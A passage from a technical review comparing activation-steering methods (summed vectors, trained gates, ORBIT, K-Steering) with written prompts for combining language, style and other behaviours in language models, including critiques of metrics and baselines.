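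A score this low reflects the settings more than steering vectors in general. Stolfo and colleagues chose a layer for each constraint and met about 30 per cent of format constraints with steering alone. A strength that suits one behaviour is also likely to be too great for several, because the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.4 times as long as either, and the sum of three is 1.7 times as long. The study gives no single-behaviour scores for these vectors, so the text may already have been broken when only one was used.

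Later work suggests that better settings would have helped. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, searched for a suitable strength for each behaviour and added the vectors at every layer. On pairs of a language with a style or safety behaviour, their summed vectors averaged a harmonic-mean score of 49.6 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for prompting. The 49.6 can't be compared directly with the 0.5, because those behaviours are looser than word ranges and a harmonic mean is more lenient than joint accuracy. The result does show that summed vectors don't always produce nonsense.

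How long the steering lasts may matter too. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered one behaviour at a time for a short stretch starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering only that token often kept much of the control that comes from steering throughout the answer, and it did less damage to the model's general abilities.

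## Activation steering tuned for combinations, against prompts

The summed vectors that did so badly in the steering-token study were all added at one layer and with one strength. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested activation steering under more favorable conditions, and also tested a written instruction on the same combinations. They share three authors, so they are not fully independent.

### Each vector at its own layer

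In September 2026, Kang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. They made language vectors from 260 examples per language, and a conciseness vector from 540 prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise". They tried four layers and five strengths for each vector. In the smaller Llama model, they chose layer 6 for language and layer 14 for conciseness, and when combining the vectors they added each one at its own layer.

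The prompt baseline used the best of three short suffixes tried for each behaviour. The combined request for German was "Answer in German. The answer should be brief." Each condition used 70 prompts. When language and conciseness were combined, steering generally had a lower average score than the prompt baseline, and its results varied more across target languages.

Kang and colleagues gave steering an advantage in the search by trying 20 settings per vector but only three prompt suffixes. They also describe no separate prompts for choosing the settings, so the results may partly reflect luck in the search. Steering still did worse than prompting. However, they chose each vector's strength with only that vector active and kept it for the combination, where a different strength might have worked better.

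They suspect that the two vectors overlap too much, because the language and conciseness directions are slightly correlated in later layers. This is only a partial explanation, since both vectors enter the smaller Llama model in the first half of its 32 layers, where the overlap is close to zero. The correlation is also stronger for languages that need more tokens, which suggests that it partly reflects text length.

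The conciseness score has a problem of its own. If L is the number of tokens in the steered answer and L₀ the number in the baseline answer, it is

conciseness = 1 − min(L/L₀, 1)

If the baseline answer to the penguin question has 300 tokens, a German answer of 150 tokens scores 0.5, one of 30 tokens 0.9, and one of 3 tokens 0.99. A developer who asked for 10 to 50 words would reject the 3-token answer, yet it gets the highest score. If the baseline answer is in English, the formula also penalises languages that need more tokens to say the same thing.

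A relevance rating from an LLM judge penalizes very short answers, but it has only three levels. Kang and colleagues list as a success this answer to a question about how vaccination protects people and what herd immunity is: "Vakzine schützt vor Infektionen: - Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen" (roughly, vaccines protect against infections: no infection, no illness, no pain). The German is ungrammatical and the answer never mentions herd immunity. A score that rewards ever shorter text should favor a method whose strength the developer can raise at will, so the score probably doesn't explain the prompt's lead.

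### Behaviours a model resists on request

Steering did better than the prompt where the second behaviour was one that safety training suppresses.

We should expect the instruction baseline to score low on behaviours that safety training teaches a model to refuse, because the baseline asks for them. The low score shows that the training worked, not that the model has trouble combining instructions. It is also very weak evidence of how a prompt would do on language, length or tone.

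The harmonic mean makes the effect larger. Suppose a prompted model scores 0.98 for language, 0.95 for relevance and 0.05 for a behaviour it nearly always refuses. The harmonic mean is 3 / (1/0.98 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.05), or about 0.14, even though the model followed the language instruction almost every time. A few such behaviours in a benchmark can sharply lower the prompt's average, so an evaluator should report them separately from behaviours the model does not refuse.

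### Gates that set the strength

A month later, Gurgurov and colleagues replaced the constant strength with one that depends on the text so far. They add a vector at every layer. For each layer, they keep the direction u fixed and train a small gate, consisting of a vector w and a number b, that computes the strength from the current activation a:

α = w·a + b,  a′ = a + αu

If the answer is already in German, the gate can lower the strength of the German vector, while a constant strength would keep applying it in full. Each gate trains on 60 example answers to make the model more likely to write such answers, with another 20 for validation. A penalty keeps α near the best constant strength, because gates trained without the penalty did worse.

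One way to combine behaviours is to switch on two separately trained gates, but each gate then receives activations that the other has altered, which never happened in its training. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore continue training both gates with both active (joint gates). In a version that needs less compute, they freeze one gate and train only the other (sequential gates).

They tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion weights on 126 pairs, each combining one of nine languages with one of 14 behaviours. The behaviours are the two directions of seven properties: step-by-step reasoning, formality, humour, truthfulness, refusal, bias and toxicity. The table gives harmonic-mean scores out of 100, averaged over all nine models. The column for one behaviour averages their published scores for the 14 behaviours.

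| Method | One behaviour alone | Language and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Joint gates | – | 82.5 |
| Sequential gates | – | 78.3 |
| Prompt | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| Independent gates | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Constant strength | 69.9 | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | – | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | – | 43.2 |

Adding a language requirement to the behaviour requirement doesn't lower the score for prompts, but it lowers the score by 20 points for constant vectors and by more than 13 for independent gates. The score for prompts doesn't fall partly because it is a harmonic mean, which can rise when a high language score is added. For example, a set of answers that scores 0.4 for behaviour and 1 for relevance has a harmonic mean of 0.57, and a perfect language score raises it to 0.67. The unchanged score for prompts could therefore hide some interference, but the losses for the two steering methods are large despite this effect.

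Training the gates together adds 17.7 points, and the sequential version gets 13.5 of them by letting just one gate adapt. This is good evidence that combining the vectors causes problems beyond those in the vectors themselves. Joint gates also beat the prompt on all nine models, by 5 to 20 points. Across 108 combinations of three behaviours, they scored at least 80 on every model. These scores are harmonic means of averages, so they don't measure the share of answers that showed all the behaviours at once.

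After joint training, the gates no longer seem to work as separate controls. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths of two independently trained gates have the same sign at 71 per cent of positions, but after joint training they agree at only 39 per cent. At most positions, one vector now pushes towards its behaviour while the other pushes away from its own. The strength of the combined push, as a fraction of the two separate strengths added together, rises slightly from 0.77 to 0.79. Gurgurov and colleagues read this as a sign of less cancellation, but a change in the vectors' relative strength could produce the same rise. Two perpendicular vectors give 0.71 when their strengths are equal and 0.79 when one is three times as strong as the other.

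### Where the lead over the prompt comes from

Most of these models decline to show two of the 14 behaviours. Prompts averaged only 8 and 15 out of 100 on those two, even when no language constraint was added. On the other 12 behaviours, tested one at a time, prompts averaged 80.9 and gates 78.7, so gates lead on single behaviours only when the two declined behaviours are included.

The same thing happens to most of the lead on pairs. For two Llama and two Qwen models, the published scores for each behaviour allow the calculation with and without these two behaviours:

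| Model | Prompt, all 14 | Joint gates, all 14 | Prompt, other 12 | Joint gates, other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 83 | 72 | 82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 78 | 86 | 84 | 86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77 | 85 | 89 | 86 |

Averaged over these four models, the joint gates' lead falls from 12 points to less than 3, and nearly all of the remaining lead comes from Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the prompt scores higher.

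Six of the behaviours concern style (formal, informal, humorous, serious, with reasoning and without), and these are the closest to what a product developer would ask for. The prompt leads on style by 3 to 11 points on three of the four models. It trails by 6 points on Llama-3.1-8B, mostly because that model did badly when the prompt told it to respond in English, one of the nine languages of the test questions. It scored 20 out of 100 on this instruction, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 81 with the same words and Gemma-2-9B scored 100. Without the English pairs, the prompt is within about a point of joint gates on style for Llama-3.1-8B.

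Single gates did poorly on informal writing, averaging 15 over the nine models, compared with 42 for prompts and 48 for a constant vector. A steering strength that adapts to the context is therefore not always better than a constant one.

### One prompt template and no adapter

The prompt baseline uses a single template, which puts the question first and then a sentence such as "Respond in German, formally, using precise and professional language." Each behaviour has one fixed clause, and Gurgurov and colleagues describe no search for better ones. They did tune the other methods, trying 12 combinations of learning rate and penalty weight for a single gate, eight strengths for K-Steering, and ten values for ORBIT's one adjustable number.

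A developer who saw the English result for Llama-3.1-8B would try other wordings, or put the instruction before the question. That would barely change the average, since it affects one language on one model. But the template may also be lowering scores where the effect is harder to notice, and excluding the declined behaviours, the lead on these four models is small enough for better wording to matter.

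A method that trains on each combination should also face fine-tuning on the same combination. The formula for a gate shows how close the two are. It can be rewritten as

a′ = (I + uwᵀ)a + bu

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. The correction uwᵀ is the product of a column and a row. LoRA's correction BA has the same form when its rank r is 1, except that here u stays fixed and training changes only w. A gate acts on the output of a layer and not on a weight matrix, but in other respects a pair of joint gates is much like a very small adapter for that pair of behaviours.

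The obvious comparison is therefore a rank-one LoRA adapter trained on the same 60 answers, but the study's baselines include no fine-tuned adapter. The adapter might do better because it can also learn the direction, or worse because 60 examples are too few to learn it. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the 82.5 is due to steering in particular or whether any small amount of training on each pair would have done as well.

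Each combination also needs its own jointly trained set of gates. The study trained 234 sets for each model, covering 126 pairs and 108 triples, and another behaviour would add nine pairs. Each set is quick to train and small to store (about 260,000 numbers for a pair in Llama-3.1-8B), but someone has to train it before a user asks for that combination.

As in the steering-token study, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote most of the training answers, but the language examples came from a translation dataset. A judge then removed answers that didn't show the behaviour. Training on these answers may therefore have given the gates some of a larger model's skill, which the prompt baseline doesn't get. An adapter trained on the same answers would have had that advantage too.

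It is also not entirely clear what data the joint gates were trained on. The method description refers to answers that show all the wanted behaviours, but according to an appendix, joint training reused the answers written for the single behaviour. If those answers were not in the target language, the gates were never trained on a complete example of the combination.

A smaller Qwen3 model graded relevance, style and truthfulness in the test. Gurgurov and colleagues compared its grades with those of two larger judges and found agreement on 91 to 93 per cent of items. But the larger judges are also Qwen3 models, so the comparison can't detect a shared bias towards Qwen3's writing style, which the gates had learned to imitate.

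### Knowledge loss under steering

A steered model can show the right behaviour and still answer questions worse. Gurgurov and colleagues tested this on two Llama models with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and Winogrande, which cover school and university subjects, science and common sense. The average accuracies were:

| Steering | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
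| One behaviour, gate | 68.1 |
| One behaviour, constant strength | 62.3 |
| Two behaviours, joint gates | 63.9 |
| Two behaviours, constant strength | 41.6 |
| Three behaviours, joint gates | 61.2 |
| Three behaviours, constant strength | 39.2 |

The loss under constant strength is larger when measured against guessing, which would score about 31 per cent on average because Winogrande has two options per question and the other tests usually have four. Unsteered models score 39 points above that level, but models steered with constant vectors for two behaviours score only about 10 points above it. Constant vectors therefore remove roughly three quarters of the models' margin over guessing, while joint gates remove about a sixth.

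A loss of 6.8 points is still a lot of accuracy to give up for a formal answer in German. Some of that loss might also occur with a written instruction, because constraints in a prompt can hurt accuracy too. Developers care about the difference between the steered model and the prompted one, so knowledge tests need the instruction baseline as much as behaviour tests do.

### ORBIT, and K-Steering tested again

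*ORBIT*, from June 2026, tries to avoid interference without any training. It describes a method of the same name that rotates activations instead of adding vectors to them. The method first gathers the directions of all the wanted behaviours into one shared subspace. It then splits each activation into a part inside this subspace and a part outside, and leaves the outside part as it is. If uₖ is the unit direction for behaviour k, the method computes for each token

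gₖ = max(0, −a·uₖ),  r = Σ gₖuₖ

and turns the inside part to point along r without changing its length. A behaviour only counts towards r if the activation currently points away from it.

Suppose the directions for German and brevity are perpendicular, and the inside part of an activation is −3 along German and −4 along brevity. The rotation changes these to 3 and 4, so both behaviours gain and the length stays at 5. Now suppose the inside part is −3 along German but already +4 along brevity. Only German needs correcting, and the printed algorithm would turn the whole inside part towards it, giving 5 and 0. The answer would then lose its existing push towards brevity. The paper's text suggests that the method may rotate only within the plane of the one behaviour that needs correcting here, which would prevent this loss.

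An optional extra push, with a strength chosen for each combination, helps when the activation has little of a behaviour to begin with.

*ORBIT* uses no steering, summed vectors, K-Steering and simpler ways to combine rotations as its main baselines. Smaller tests add MAT-Steer and one other trained method. No baseline uses written instructions, although the system prompts used to make the vectors could have served as a prompting baseline, as in the original K-Steering study.

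On Llama-3.1-8B with two conversational tones at once, an LLM judge gave the unsteered model 4.98 out of 10, summed vectors 5.67 and ORBIT 6.09. With three tones, summed vectors scored slightly higher than ORBIT, 5.74 to 5.65. ORBIT's lead was larger with two personality traits, where it scored 3.36 and summed vectors scored 2.27. ORBIT mostly improved on the older steering method, but its scores leave much of the scale unused, so a prompt simply asking for a casual and empathetic answer could easily have scored higher.

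General ability suffered little in these tests. On Qwen-2.5-7B with three behaviours, accuracy on six short benchmarks fell by about one point on average.

When Gurgurov and colleagues tested ORBIT on language pairs, it scored slightly below constant vectors overall and beat them on only three of the nine models. Its score ranged from 27 on Qwen-2.5-3B to 67 on Aya-Expanse-8B. They call this result consistent with ORBIT's published performance, but in the original tests ORBIT usually beat summed vectors. Either ORBIT works better for tones and traits than for languages, or a difference between the two set-ups affected the results.

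K-Steering did poorly in both papers. *ORBIT* used a small non-linear network, as the original does, and K-Steering's scores for two or three behaviours were close to those of the unsteered model. Gurgurov and colleagues instead used a linear classifier, whose gradient can only mix a few fixed directions. The 43.2 in their table is therefore a score for a simplified version, and is weak evidence about K-Steering as published.
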